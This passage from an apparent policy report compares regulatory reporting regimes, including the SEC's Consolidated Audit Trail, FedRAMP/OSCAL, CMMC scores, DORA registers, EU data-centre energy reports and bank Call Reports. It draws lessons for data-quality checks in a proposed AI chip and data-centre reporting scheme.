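American stock-market regulators chose the opposite approach after the "flash crash" of 2010, when shares temporarily lost nearly $1 trillion within minutes. To reconstruct events in a market, regulators had to combine records from many exchanges and brokers. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) told the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a single database of orders in shares and share options. The exchanges declared it complete in July 2024.

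Every firm that handles an order reports its actions in a common format. Suppose a pension fund sends an order to Broker A, which passes it to Broker B, which sends it to an exchange. Each firm reports its own step with an identifier for the order. The database links these steps into what the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) calls a "daisy chain" and gives the chain one number. The exchange doesn't have to know about the pension fund. Shared contract numbers could solve the landlord's problem in the same way.

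Collecting every event is useful mainly because it lets regulators see orders that never became trades. In "spoofing", a trader misleads others about demand by placing orders they intend to cancel. The SEC's older system, electronic blue sheets, covers only completed trades, so an investigator who relied on it would miss the cancelled orders. The SEC has also used the database in prosecuting an alleged $47 million scheme to trade ahead of others' orders, according to CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool*.

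Its cost has been much higher than the SEC expected:

| | 2016 forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Events per year | 14.6 trillion | 109 trillion in 2022, 116 trillion in 2023, 154 trillion in 2024 |
| Annual running cost | $55.8 million | $249 million in the first 2025 budget, cut to $188 million by November 2025; $156 million budgeted for 2026 |

The SEC's cost forecast was too low because there were more than ten times as many events as it expected. The forecast works out at $3.82 per million events, while the first 2025 budget, divided by the previous year's events, comes to about $1.62. Quotes for share options grew especially fast, from a median of 8.8 billion a day in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025. Building the system cost more than $500 million on top of the running costs, according to Accounting Today's *SEC reduces cost of consolidated audit trail*.

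A common format did not eliminate errors, either. Before FINRA retired its own older database in 2021, it required the new one to have an error rate of at most 5% before firms corrected their reports and 2% afterwards. The actual rates could be far lower, but even 0.01% would mean 15 billion faulty events a year at 2024 volumes. Corrections take time, so regulators receive the final, linked data only on the fifth day after a trade.

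Citadel Securities and a trade group challenged the SEC's plan for dividing the database's costs, and in July 2025 a federal appeals court struck the plan down. Bloomberg Government's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025) reports that the court suspended its ruling to give the SEC time for an economic analysis. In March 2026 the SEC approved a new plan that splits the fees equally among the exchanges, buyers' brokers and sellers' brokers, and opponents challenged it within days. A separate case in Texas challenges the SEC's authority to require the database at all.

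Meanwhile the SEC has been shrinking the system. The SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026) ended the daily delivery of provisional order numbers, and regulators will now get them only when the SEC asks. Operators may delete data older than three years, according to RegAlert's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (2026), and they face a spending cap. XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026) reports that the SEC also limited industry-funded functions for which regulators had little demand.

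On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed taking over the database from the 29 exchanges and associations that run it and funding it with money from Congress. Comments are due by 25 January 2027, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Brokers could probably keep the present reporting format, according to National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*, but written procedures for correcting errors would replace the numerical accuracy thresholds. SIFMA, an association of brokers and banks, supports direct SEC control and funding in *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, after years of complaints about privacy and cost.

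### How the database lost its customers' names

Under the original plan, the database would have held investors' names, addresses, dates of birth and social security numbers. The SEC let the operators drop social security numbers, account numbers and full dates of birth in 2020, and the names and addresses of individual Americans in February 2025. In January 2026 it extended the 2025 exemption to foreigners and companies and allowed the operators to delete the personal details they already held.

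Regulators can still follow one investor's orders across several brokers because the database gives each investor a code. If they need a name, they ask the broker for it. Because the names stay with the brokers, regulators can analyze orders centrally and identify a suspicious trader without the government holding a list of everyone who owns shares.

Replacing customers' names with codes would be a good starting point for usage logs, but it would protect cloud customers less well than share traders, because millions of people trade shares and a data centre may have only 50 customers. If customer C-0412 rents another 20,000 chips, people in the industry may guess which AI developer it is and that it is about to train a new model. Files sent to a regulator should therefore contain only the detail the regulator will use.

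### Matching the detail to the rule

Stock-market regulators need raw events because a trader can place and cancel an order within a second. BIS's limit concerns how much computing power a customer can use, which changes much more slowly. A data centre that logged the user of each of its 10,000 chips every minute would produce 432 million lines in a 30-day month, while a monthly summary for 50 customers could have 50 lines.

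In the summary, a provider should report each customer's peak computing power as well as total hours of chip use, along with the country of the customer's ultimate parent. For example, if a restricted company rents 1,000 H100s for the first half of a month and none for the second, its average is 500 chips, or 7.9 million TPP, which is below the limit, but its peak of 15.8 million TPP is above it. Customers that need a licence would have to be named in the application anyway.

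Even a good summary leaves out things that nobody thought to ask for. The draft of ISO/IEC 24970 notes that developers can't fully know what is worth logging until an AI system is running. A regulator could allow for this by having firms keep raw usage logs for five years, in a fixed format, and send extracts on request. The SEC's blue sheets have worked like this since the late 1980s. Brokers answer the SEC's questions in a standard electronic layout instead of sending all their data every day.

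A firm might alter its logs before an inspector asks for them. To discourage this, the regulator could require firms to send it a daily *hash*, a short code that software calculates from the whole log file. Changing a single entry would change the code, so an inspector could recalculate it years later and see whether the file had changed. The code reveals practically nothing about the customers. However, it can't show that the log was accurate when the firm created it, so inspectors would still need to compare a sample with invoices or network records.

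Door and administrator logs can stay on site, as they do in the laboratories. They contain employees' names and movements, and a regulator has little use for a full list of visitors to a data centre. It does need prompt reports of a missing server or a copied model, and the firm could attach the few relevant log entries to those reports. The case for sending more is strongest for usage logs, because a customer that spreads its rentals over five providers looks small in each provider's records. To add up the rentals, a regulator needs all five summaries, with the same customer code in each.

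## Control measures: describing security in a common language

Two people who count the chips in a data hall should get the same number, but they may still disagree about whether the hall is secure, because a security control is a claim about how something works. For example, a firm may say that it closes the accounts of staff who leave, but an inspector will see evidence for only a few of those departures.

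Security specialists have built a common vocabulary for claims about security controls. American cloud providers, banks and defence contractors have used parts of it for years, and their experience shows that making security reports accurate is much harder than making them comparable.

### One control from catalogue to signature

NIST's Special Publication 800-53 is a catalogue of more than 1,000 controls. One of them, PS-4, deals with people who leave their jobs. Its first part requires an organisation to disable a leaver's access to its systems within a set time. NIST leaves the time blank, since an hour may suit a data centre that holds a valuable AI model but would be needlessly strict for a library.

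A *baseline* is a selection of controls for one class of system, with many of the blanks filled in. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which vets cloud services for US government agencies, publishes several. Its High baseline has 410 controls and sets the PS-4 deadline for disabling a departing employee's access at one hour, compared with four hours in the Moderate baseline.

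The provider then writes a *security plan* to explain how it meets each control. For PS-4, a data centre might write this (the example is invented):

> When the personnel office records a departure, the login system closes all the person's accounts. If the link between the two systems fails, the night supervisor closes the accounts by hand.

In the *assessment*, an outsider checks whether this happens. NIST tells assessors to read documents, interview staff and run tests. For PS-4, an assessor could compare each leaver's departure time with the time the login system closed their accounts. Suppose 200 people left during the year and ten kept their access too long. An assessor who checks 25 leavers at random has about a 25% chance of missing all ten.

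The last step is the *attestation*, in which the assessor signs a statement that the provider meets the baseline. BIS's withdrawn data centre guidelines called for one every year. An official who received only this statement would not learn how many leavers the assessor had checked or how the firm had interpreted the control.

Even a control as precise as cancelling a departing engineer's access within one hour (PS-4) depends on interpretation. If the hour starts when the personnel office records the departure, a firm that records departures three days late can meet the limit every time while its former engineers still have access. Another firm may start the hour when the engineer walks out. Both will report "PS-4, one hour, in place". In a rented building, two firms also have to act, because the landlord cancels the engineer's door pass and the chip owner cancels the login.

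### The same control in a machine-readable file

NIST and FedRAMP began work in 2016 on the Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL), which lets computers read all of these documents. It has separate file types for the catalogue, the baseline, the security plan and the assessment results, and they all use the same codes. In a security plan, the data centre's entry for PS-4 would look roughly like this (shortened, with a name in place of the login system's long identifier):

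```json
{
  "control-id": "ps-4",
  "set-parameters": [
    { "param-id": "ps-04_odp.01", "values": ["one hour"] }
  ],
  "statements": [{
    "statement-id": "ps-4_smt.a",
    "by-components": [{
      "component-uuid": "login-system",
      "description": "Closes all accounts when the personnel office records a departure.",
      "implementation-status": { "state": "implemented" }
    }]
  }]
}
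```

Software can check that PS-4 exists in the catalogue, that the firm has filled in the blank, that "one hour" matches the High baseline, and that the login system appears in the firm's list of equipment. FedRAMP has published software for such "business rule checks" to replace as much of its staff's manual work as possible.

But a person typed the word "implemented", and the file would still be valid even if nobody had ever connected the login system to the personnel office. It would also be valid if the description read "We comply with this requirement".

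Software can do more if it reads data from the firm's systems instead of the firm's written descriptions. An early 2026 FedRAMP proposal called such data "deterministic telemetry", meaning that it comes straight from an authoritative source and others could reproduce it. The proposal excluded text from generative AI. For PS-4, a program could compare the two systems every night and check all 200 leavers instead of 25. It would find the ten late closures if the personnel records were complete and on time, but it would miss a contractor who was never in those records and an engineer who still knew the password to a shared account.

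Some controls produce much less telemetry. A guard who taps a badge reader at each corner of a building leaves a record of the patrol, but the record doesn't show whether the guard would have noticed a hole in the fence.

### Faster approvals, but not because of the format

FedRAMP had good reason to want machine-readable files, because automatic checks would let providers catch many mistakes before submitting a package. FedRAMP (2024) described how reviewers find mistakes, the provider corrects and resubmits the package, and the reviewers start again, with each pass taking months.

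Approvals then became much faster. In the autumn of 2024, final authorisation was taking more than a year and sometimes nearly two, according to FedRAMP (2025), and by September 2025 final review took less than 30 days, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same stage. The General Services Administration (GSA), which houses the programme, linked the improvement to FedRAMP 20x, a new process built around automation, and said that authorisation times fell to about five weeks "as a result" (GSA, 2025).

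OSCAL can't have sped up the reviews. FedRAMP completed 131 authorisations under its old process in the 2025 fiscal year and only 13 under 20x, and it reported that none of the hundred or more packages it processed under the old rules in 2025 used OSCAL.

FedRAMP's account of the year points to two other causes. The program moved nearly all of its staff onto a backlog of almost 90 services, and its board narrowed the final review. Reviewers had been trying to eliminate all risk, but now they only had to make sure agencies had the information to judge the risk for themselves. The narrower review would save time regardless of format.

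The 20x pilots are more relevant, although they changed the content of the reports as well as the format. A provider demonstrates a shorter set of "key security indicators", using automatic tests as far as possible, instead of describing each control. The provider also doesn't need an agency sponsor. According to FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap*, providers submitted 26 packages between 30 May and 18 August 2025, and the first approvals came in late July. FedRAMP had reviewed 13 packages by the end of September. It had set few rules on presentation, and the packages ranged from excellent to "terribly confusing".

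The second pilot, at the Moderate level, began on 18 November 2025 and drew 14 qualifying submissions. FedRAMP (2026) lists machine-readable submissions "with consistent schema files" among seven practices that significantly sped up its reviews. This is the most direct evidence that a common format saves reviewers time, but FedRAMP doesn't report how long reviews took with and without such files. The participants were also atypical, since the first three had all passed the earlier pilot and each got five to six hours with FedRAMP's leaders before submitting, according to FedTech's *FedRAMP 20x Is Live. Now What?* (2026).

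The FedRAMP 20x process is now open to everyone, but it's too early for good figures. The AI company Perplexity was the first to earn a full "Class C" certification, roughly the old Moderate level, according to FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*. Nearly 100 products were in the queue at the time, and none had a 20x certification at the High level, which BIS wanted for data centres.

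FedRAMP has also tried to make providers under the old process use machine-readable files. It proposed to refuse new packages in any other form from 30 September 2026 and, a year later, to revoke the certification of existing services that had not converted. Most commenters objected that converting years of manual documents would be very complex. FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome from RFC-0024 Rev5 Machine-Readable Packages* (2026) kept the full requirement only for the High level and moved the date for new applicants at that level to 1 May 2027. Other providers may use structured text, but not Word or Excel files. Since FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) closes the old process to new applicants on 11 June 2027, the full requirement will apply to them for about six weeks if both dates hold.

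A chip regulator could easily repeat this history. Agencies couldn't read OSCAL files, so providers had no reason to produce them, and without files agencies had no reason to buy the tools. FedRAMP decided against building the tools itself because it would have needed at least three to five times its budget. A regulator that publishes a schema for security reports should expect little use of it until somebody supplies software to fill it in and an official reads the completed reports.

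### How banks merged their supervisors' questions

Several supervisors asked American banks about the same controls in different words, so a bank might describe three times how it removes departing employees' access. In 2018 the industry published a common set of questions, now called the Cyber Risk Institute Profile after the non-profit body that maintains it. It condensed about 2,300 provisions from supervisors' rules and guidance into 277 statements that a bank could assess. The supervisors' assessment tool at the time had 533 items.

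Each statement cites the provisions it came from, so a bank can reuse one answer for several supervisors. The number of statements depends on how much damage the bank's failure could do, so a small lender answers fewer than a global bank. In August 2025 the supervisors retired their own tool and named the Profile as one of the alternatives.

A bank's workload may not fall as much as the number of questions, however, because a statement that merges eight provisions has to satisfy the strictest of them, and the bank still has to gather the evidence. The Profile is good evidence that regulators' security questions overlap enough to merge, but these figures don't show that the answers became more accurate.

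Its answer options are worth copying. Besides "yes" and "no", a bank can report that a control is partly in place, or that it relies on a compensating control. A data centre that takes four hours to close accounts but lets nobody log in from outside the building could then report the login restriction as a compensating control, whereas a yes-or-no form would encourage a misleading answer.

### What happened when assessors checked the scores

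The best data on whether firms describe their controls accurately come from American defence contractors, which must meet 110 security requirements in another NIST publication, SP 800-171. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it hasn't met, so the lowest possible score is −203. Contractors score themselves in a "Basic" assessment, and the government scores them in a "Medium" or "High" one. The Defense Department has a different level of confidence in each type, according to the Federal Register (2020).

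The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) requires the contractor to report its result in a fixed format. For each security plan, the contractor gives the site codes, a brief description, the date, the total score and the date by which it expects to reach 110. This format makes scores easy to compare but doesn't show which requirements a firm failed. A firm that failed two five-point requirements and one that failed ten one-point requirements would both report 100.

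The self-assessed scores were also far too high, at least among some of the firms the government checked. Etactics, a compliance software company, describes a presentation in which a Pentagon assessor compared self-assessed and government scores for 16 assessments. The self-assessments averaged about 56 and the government's Medium assessments about −58, a gap of 114 points on a 313-point scale.

Only sixteen firms were included, and they may not have been typical. A Medium assessment is mainly a review of the security plan, and assessors don't accept a plan that only repeats the requirement or says the firm meets it. Some of the missing points may therefore reflect bad descriptions of good security. Either way, the government could learn little from the self-reported scores about what an assessor would conclude.

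Two legal cases show how large the gap between reported and actual scores can be. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, reported 104 in January 2021, but a consultant it hired later found that the true score was −142 and that only 22% of the controls were in place, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. For the first three years of its contracts, it had no proper written security plan. It agreed to pay $4.6 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. Another contractor, LOGZONE, reported a perfect 110, but government assessors scored it at −170, according to Petronella Technology Group, a security consultancy. Prosecutors choose cases with big gaps, so these two firms don't show how large the average gap is.

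Contractors have become less sure of their scores. In a May 2026 survey of 302 contractors for CyberSheath, which sells compliance services, the average self-reported score rose to 51, from 33 a year earlier. Over the same year, the share who were extremely or very confident that their score was accurate fell from 89% to 65%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (2026). Confidence may have fallen because firms checked their scores more carefully ahead of that November, when outside assessments were due to become a condition of many contracts. The government suspended that step in July, after the survey.

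### Copied text and evidence fields

Critics of templates argue that they teach firms to fill in templates. For example, a consultant may write one good paragraph about PS-4 that fifty clients paste into their plans. According to FedRAMP's proposal, NIST reviewed federal agencies' security plans in 1990 and could not tell whether they were real planning tools or "only artifacts produced to satisfy an external submission requirement". The plans were also inconsistent, so NIST recommended a standard format. FedRAMP thinks today's plans are at best slightly better than the ones that format produced.

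A firm also can't fill in a template with information it doesn't have. FedRAMP's reviewers spent years asking Microsoft for diagrams of how GCC High, one of its government cloud products, encrypts data moving between servers. According to ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, the reviewers eventually supplied a template showing the level of detail they wanted, but never received diagrams that detailed. Microsoft says that it provided comprehensive documentation and that no standard for such diagrams existed. But people who had helped build Microsoft's cloud services told ProPublica that the company's own engineers had struggled to map them. FedRAMP approved GCC High in late 2024, largely because agencies were already using it.

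FedRAMP has since moved away from its own templates. FedRAMP (2026) plans to specify in machine-readable form what each document must contain and to let providers decide how to present it. It will also stop requiring diagrams.

A better reply to the critics is to keep the common fields but ask for evidence in them. A report on PS-4 could look like this (the entries are invented):

| Field | Entry | How to check it |
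|---|---|---|
| Control and time limit | PS-4, one hour | Software compares it with the baseline |
| Start of the hour | End of the person's last shift | An official reads it |
| People covered | Employees and contractors with a login | An assessor compares it with payroll and contracts |
| Result, January to June | 190 of 200 leavers within the hour; longest delay three days | Software compares all the records, or an assessor takes a sample |
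| Last outside check | 12 May 2026, 25 leavers | The regulator asks the assessor for the working papers |

A firm that copies "190 of 200" from another firm's plan is lying about a number that an assessor can recalculate. The second row also shows that the two firms start timing at different points. But the firm that honestly reported 190 of 200 has also admitted ten failures. If the regulator punishes it and accepts a bare "yes" from another firm, more firms will answer with only "yes" next year.

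Firms may also concentrate on what the fields measure. A data centre could close accounts within minutes but neglect shared passwords because no field covers them. The main protection against this is an assessor with time to look beyond the fields. The defence scores suggest that outside checks expose weak descriptions.

Outside assessment also has weaknesses. The firm under assessment usually chooses and pays the assessor. A former FedRAMP reviewer told ProPublica that two of Microsoft's assessors, Coalfire and Kratos, had privately admitted that they couldn't get the information they needed for a proper assessment. Kratos stands by its official assessment, which recommended the product. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to report such concerns in confidence. This helped it learn of problems, but it also suggests that FedRAMP didn't fully trust the signed reports.

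Assessors may be scarce, too. The Defense Department relies on about 200,000 companies and planned to have private firms assess many of them, but GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) found that the department hadn't documented what it would do if there were too few assessors. AI chips would be easier to cover because a few companies own most of them. A regulator could appoint the assessors for the largest sites and bill the owners.

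Assessors in the second 20x pilot liked the new process but weren't sure how deeply to test. A format for security reports therefore needs instructions for the assessor as well as the firm, such as how many former employees to sample and what counts as a failure.

### Controls for AI systems and model weights

None of this vocabulary was designed for AI. The general controls still apply, since a thief with a former engineer's password can steal a model's weights as easily as any other file. But the catalogue barely covers problems such as a customer reconstructing a model by sending it millions of questions.

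NIST plans to fill the gaps with *overlays*, sets of additions and changes to the existing controls for a particular kind of system. In August 2025 it proposed five, covering generative AI, predictive AI, single AI agents, teams of agents, and the work of AI developers. An overlay for developers could, for instance, keep PS-4 and also require a firm to replace any encryption key that a departing employee had used to access the weights. Firms and assessors who already know the codes would only need to learn the changes.

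RAND, an American research institute, instead defined security levels by the attackers a developer can probably stop. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024) describes five levels, including level 1 for amateurs, level 3 for criminal gangs, and level 5 for top-priority operations by the most capable states. Nevo and colleagues thought that reaching level 5 would take years of further work and help from governments. In 2025 a group called the SL5 Task Force began to turn level 5 into specific requirements.

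A security level is useful for setting a goal but hard to report truthfully. A firm can count the accounts it closed on time, but has no similar way to measure whether its defences would stop a foreign intelligence service. The names of levels are also easy to confuse. In May 2025 Anthropic began to apply a standard called "ASL-3", with security measures aimed mainly at attackers outside governments. Its number is based on how dangerous a model's abilities are, while the number in RAND's "SL3" is based on how strong an attacker the defences can stop. A common format would need one field for the attacker a firm is preparing for and another for the controls it has in place.

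The EU's voluntary Code of Practice comes close to describing security in a common language. Under its security part, signatories that develop the most powerful general-purpose models state which attackers they intend to resist. An appendix lists measures such as an internal register of every device that stores the model's weights. Developers may substitute other measures that achieve the same aim, which suits firms with very different systems. But the code doesn't give the measures identifiers from a common catalogue, so an official comparing two developers would have to read both descriptions and decide which measures correspond.

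## Whether common formats produce accurate data

American defence contractors reported their security scores in identical fields, and at least some of the scores were far too high. Security scores involve judgement, though, so they may be an unfair test of the second premise of the case for a common format, that firms will file accurate data. A better test is the experience of other regulators, which have used common formats to collect plainer facts, such as a supplier's name, a building's electricity use or the terms of a trade.

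A computer can find nearly all errors in a report's form, such as an empty field or a company code that doesn't exist. But a false or misunderstood entry looks the same as a correct one. For example, if an operator enters 32 for its racks where the regulator wanted the number of chips, the entry is still a valid number. Officials can usually find such errors only by comparing the entry with evidence from outside the report.

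### A trial run for a register of technology suppliers

Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), financial firms keep a register of their technology suppliers, made up of linked tables of companies, contracts, suppliers and the business functions that depend on them. Supervisors wanted to know which suppliers' failure could disrupt many firms at once. In 2024, before filing became compulsory, the EU's three financial supervisory authorities invited firms to join a trial.

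The European Banking Authority's *ESAs workshop on DORA dry run lessons learnt and data quality* (2024), a set of slides, reports that the authorities received 1,039 registers and immediately discarded 92 for basic faults, such as a wrong file name or a missing first table. They ran 116 checks on the other 947. Only 6.5% of these, about 62 registers, passed every check, but half of the rest failed fewer than five.

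The authorities counted 235,000 failures, or about 250 per register. Since many registers failed only a few different checks, firms probably repeated the same few mistakes across many rows. A bank that misreads one column will fill it in wrongly for every supplier, but it can correct every row at once.

The most common fault was a missing compulsory entry, especially the codes that identify suppliers and their parent companies. The second most common was an invalid legal entity identifier (LEI), the 20-character code that identifies a company worldwide. The authorities checked each LEI against the public list and were surprised that firms gave more invalid LEIs for financial companies, presumably members of their own groups, than for suppliers.

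The trial also exposed faults in the checks. One check rejected repeated entries that the authorities' guidance had told firms to make, and two others treated an optional field as compulsory. The authorities switched off all three. If they had gone straight to compulsory filing, they would have rejected registers from firms that had followed the instructions.

They then rewrote parts of the instructions and stopped asking firms to convert every amount into one currency. The European Commission dropped expired contracts from the register and let firms identify EU suppliers by a number from the national business registers instead of an LEI. Most EU companies already had such a number, but the official search tool allowed only manual searches, so a bank with hundreds of suppliers had to look up each supplier's number individually.

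None of the checks tested the firms' judgement. Firms listed 18,387 business functions and classed 80% of them as critical. They may have entered the critical ones first, since the trial asked only for their best efforts. But if the share is that high across all their functions, the label won't help a supervisor much in deciding where to look.

### Two compulsory rounds

Firms had little time to apply what they had learned. The Commission adopted the final templates on 29 November 2024, and national authorities had to pass the completed registers to the EU authorities by 30 April 2025. In Germany alone, about 3,600 institutions had to file, according to KPMG's *Neue Meldeanforderungen im Third-Party-Risk-Management* (2025). A firm that left out a value was now asked to file again. The authorities applied technical checks, data-model checks, business rules and checks of company codes, according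 to EBA's *Explanation of data quality feedback from Registers of information (RoI) validations* (2025).

The required format varied between authorities. *DORA Register of Information* (2025), by AFME, a lobby group for banks and other firms in Europe's financial markets, reports that national authorities required the register as an XML file, a CSV file or a zipped CSV file, while the European Central Bank supplied an Excel template. Authorities also interpreted the EU's validation rules differently. Some rejected a file before they had finished reviewing it, so a firm could correct one fault, resubmit the file and then learn of another. Vague error messages made it hard to find faults as small as a capital letter in the wrong place. Some of the practice firms had gained in the trial was wasted because the authorities later changed the templates and withdrew the tool used in it.

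AFME's members would like lighter duties, but regulators' actions support much of this account. Luxembourg's regulator, the CSSF, published *Guidance for correction of most frequent issues* (2025) during the first round. The Central Bank of Ireland has since made its error messages more specific and now shows several at once, according to its *Reporting Registers of Information*.

AFME complained that banks had to give an LEI for many suppliers, even though no law required the suppliers to have one. A server maker that had to report company codes for every reseller and end user would have the same problem, particularly with small firms abroad.

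The registers were still good enough for their main purpose. Supervisors collected them in April and May 2025, according to Banco de España's *Supervision of Critical ICT Third-Party Providers*. On 18 November the EU authorities published a list of 19 critical suppliers, chosen with the help of the registers, according to the Joint Committee of the ESAs' *Joint Committee Annual Report 2025* (2026). A supplier that serves thousands of financial firms appears in thousands of registers, so supervisors will find it even if some firms misspell its name. But when an official is looking for 60 missing chips, a single wrong entry in one report could hide them all.

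BVI's *Information Einreichungsperiode Informationsregister 2026*, from the German fund industry's association, told members to expect no technical changes to the EU's reporting taxonomy for the 2026 round. But the authorities applied the existing checks to more fields, and Luxembourg's regulator, CSSF, warned in *DORA* (2026) that it might therefore reject a register it had accepted the year before. According to the Luxembourg bankers' association ABBL, firms there were still leaving out compulsory fields, using inconsistent codes and breaking the links between tables. By 16 March, two weeks before the deadline, CSSF had received registers from only 40% of the firms that owed one.

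The EU authorities also planned further checks for April on files that had already passed the usual ones. The Irish central bank said these would catch entries such as a parent company with the code "9999999DUMMY99999999" and a supplier named "not applicable". The dummy code is 20 characters long, like a real LEI. Some firms had apparently filled in compulsory fields without supplying the information.

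*DORA Additional Data Quality Feedback* (2026), from Sweden's financial regulator, Finansinspektionen, describes 23 of these extra checks and reports that the previous round revealed several shortcomings. Most of the checks deal with names and codes. One compares a firm's total assets with its other filings where possible, a rare test of whether an entry is true. Malta's regulator, the MFSA, warned in *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554 on Digital Operational Resilience for the Financial Sector* (2026) that a register already marked "Accepted" could be returned, with a corrected version due by 30 April.

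Established reports have far fewer faults in form. Only 0.04% of the error rules the EBA ran across its reporting platform in 2025 failed, according to EBA's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), while failures in the 2024 trial came to 2.5% of the data points. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the EBA measures 15 working days after the deadline, when firms have had time to make corrections, whereas the trial allowed no second attempt. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that faults in form become rare once filing is routine.

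### Energy reports from 770 data centres

The EU's database of data centres' energy use is the existing scheme closest to a chip inventory. Regulation 2024/1364 requires operators with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report 24 figures a year, including floor area, power, electricity, water and data traffic. Fifty servers with eight H100s each would reach the 500-kilowatt threshold.

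In the first round, in 2024, 770 of an estimated 2,199 data centres (35%) reported, according to the European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), prepared by the consultancy EY and two research institutes. The true compliance rate was probably higher, because nobody knew how many of the 2,199 were large enough to have to report. The 2,199 figure also came partly from a directory that operators join voluntarily. Germany had reports from 335 of an estimated 456 data centres, Ireland from 18 of 123 and Czechia from none of 50. Differences in data centre size alone are unlikely to explain these gaps. Ireland, for example, had struggled to set up a system for collecting the data.

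Operators that did report filled in most of the fields. Only about 3% gave no usable figure for total electricity use, but 27% gave none for the temperature of their waste heat. The regulation let them leave out many of the figures in the first year if they explained why.

Many of the figures they gave were implausible, though how many depends on the test. One check required a data centre's installed power, in kilowatts, to be no higher than its annual energy use, in kilowatt-hours, and 97.2% of entries passed. This test is very weak, because any data centre that runs at full power for an hour passes it. A stricter test used *full load hours*, which is annual energy use divided by installed power, and treated anything below 50 or above 8,760, the number of hours in a year, as suspect. Only 68.7% passed. The analysts judged 76.8% of data centres reliable overall, but they evidently calculated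 this figure and the 68.7% on different groups of data centres, so neither gives a precise error rate.

A few bad entries can badly distort an average. The average installed power was 17,075 kilowatts, about 13 times the median of 1,287, so an official who relied on the average would have greatly overestimated the power of a typical data centre. The analysts suspected that outliers or confused units caused gaps of this kind. If one 10-megawatt data centre had entered its power in watts instead of kilowatts, that mistake alone would have raised the average across the 756 entries by about 13,000 kilowatts.

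Range checks can also reject true figures. A new data centre may run its cooling system for months before most of its servers arrive. Its power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is total electricity divided by the electricity that the computing equipment uses, will then be extremely high. The analysts therefore accepted extreme values if other entries explained them. They were also preparing warnings that would appear while operators typed, when mistakes are easiest to correct.

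Warnings won't help an operator report a figure it doesn't have. Colocation sites made up 54% of the data centres that reported, and their operators often lack the figures because the tenants hold them. The landlord asked for usage logs has the same problem.

The fields for server and storage capacity are the closest to an equipment inventory, but they are among the weakest. They apply only to recent installations, so an operator with a hall full of older servers may have little to report. Colocation operators may give estimates in the first two rounds. The analysts also thought the measure of server capacity might be too vague to capture the performance of servers with GPUs, the machines an AI regulator would most want to know about.

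The Commission designed this reporting as the first phase of an EU rating scheme for data centres, and it addressed the rating in a 2026 proposal. A public rating would give operators a stronger reason to file, but also a reason to overstate their efficiency. Suppose a data centre uses 15 million kilowatt-hours, of which its computing equipment uses 10 million. Its PUE is 1.5. If the operator counts 1 million kilowatt-hours of cooling as computing, the reported PUE falls to 1.36. Both figures are within the normal range, so an official would have to inspect the meters to tell which was right.

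### Two reports of every derivatives trade

A second report of the same event can reveal errors that look plausible in the first. Regulators have tried this on a very large scale with derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. After the 2008 financial crisis, the G20 agreed to make firms report these contracts to central databases. Reporting began in the United States at the end of 2012 and in the EU in February 2014.

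The early American derivatives data were close to useless. In March 2013 Scott O'Malia, a commissioner at the US derivatives regulator, said that staff could not use the files to find the "London Whale", a JPMorgan trader whose positions had cost the bank more than $6 billion the year before. The regulator had told firms what to report but left much of the format to the companies that ran the databases, so the same field could arrive in several forms.

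The EU requires both parties to report each trade, much as exporting and importing countries both declare chemical shipments. The databases can pair the two reports only if both contain the same trade code. If a bank files a trade under one code and a pension fund files it under another, the regulator sees two trades, each missing half its information. In 2021, seven years after reporting began, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) found that about 47% of open trades outside clearing houses had no matching report.

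Regulators around the world gradually agreed on common identifiers and data definitions that they might have settled at the start. The LEI came first, in 2012. In 2017 they published guidance on a unique code for each trade, including who should create it, and on a code for each type of product. In 2018 they added common definitions for the most important data fields. American firms switched to a revised format in December 2022 and European firms in April 2024, when the EU's list grew to 203 fields.

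European data have since improved and supervisors are using them more, according to TradeInformer's *ESMA says data quality improving across major reporting regimes*, which summarises ESMA's *Report on quality and use of data 2025* (2026). The improvement can't all be due to the new format, because ESMA and national regulators have also built shared dashboards and pursued firms over bad data.

Moving from the first filings to a largely common set of definitions took more than a decade, partly because each change of format meant rebuilding systems at thousands of firms. A chip regulator that wants to match sellers' reports with buyers' should therefore decide before the first filing who assigns each delivery its number. Matching reports don't prove that a delivery took place, because the buyer and seller can agree to lie, but neither can pass off a false report without the other's help.

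### Bank reports that the sender checks first

American banks' Call Reports improved much faster. Every bank files one each quarter with its balance sheet and income. Until 2005, supervisors' staff looked for mistakes after banks submitted their figures, then contacted the banks to resolve them. For the third quarter of 2005, supervisors published the checks in a form that banks' own software could run, and introduced a central system that accepted a report only after the bank had addressed any failed checks.

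A bank must correct its figures if they fail certain checks, for example if its loans by type don't add up to its total loans. Other checks flag unusual values, such as a sudden jump in bad loans, which the bank may keep if it explains them in writing. A chip report could use both kinds of check. A firm would have to correct stocks and flows that don't reconcile, but it could report five times as many broken chips as last time if it explained the cause, such as a flood.

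In 2006 the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, through which American bank supervisors coordinate, compared the old and new reporting systems. Under the old system, 66% of reports were clean when they arrived, and about 30% of banks had sums that didn't add up. Under the new one, 95% of original filings met the requirements, and all of the sums added up. An analyst could also handle 550 to 600 banks, up from 450 to 500.

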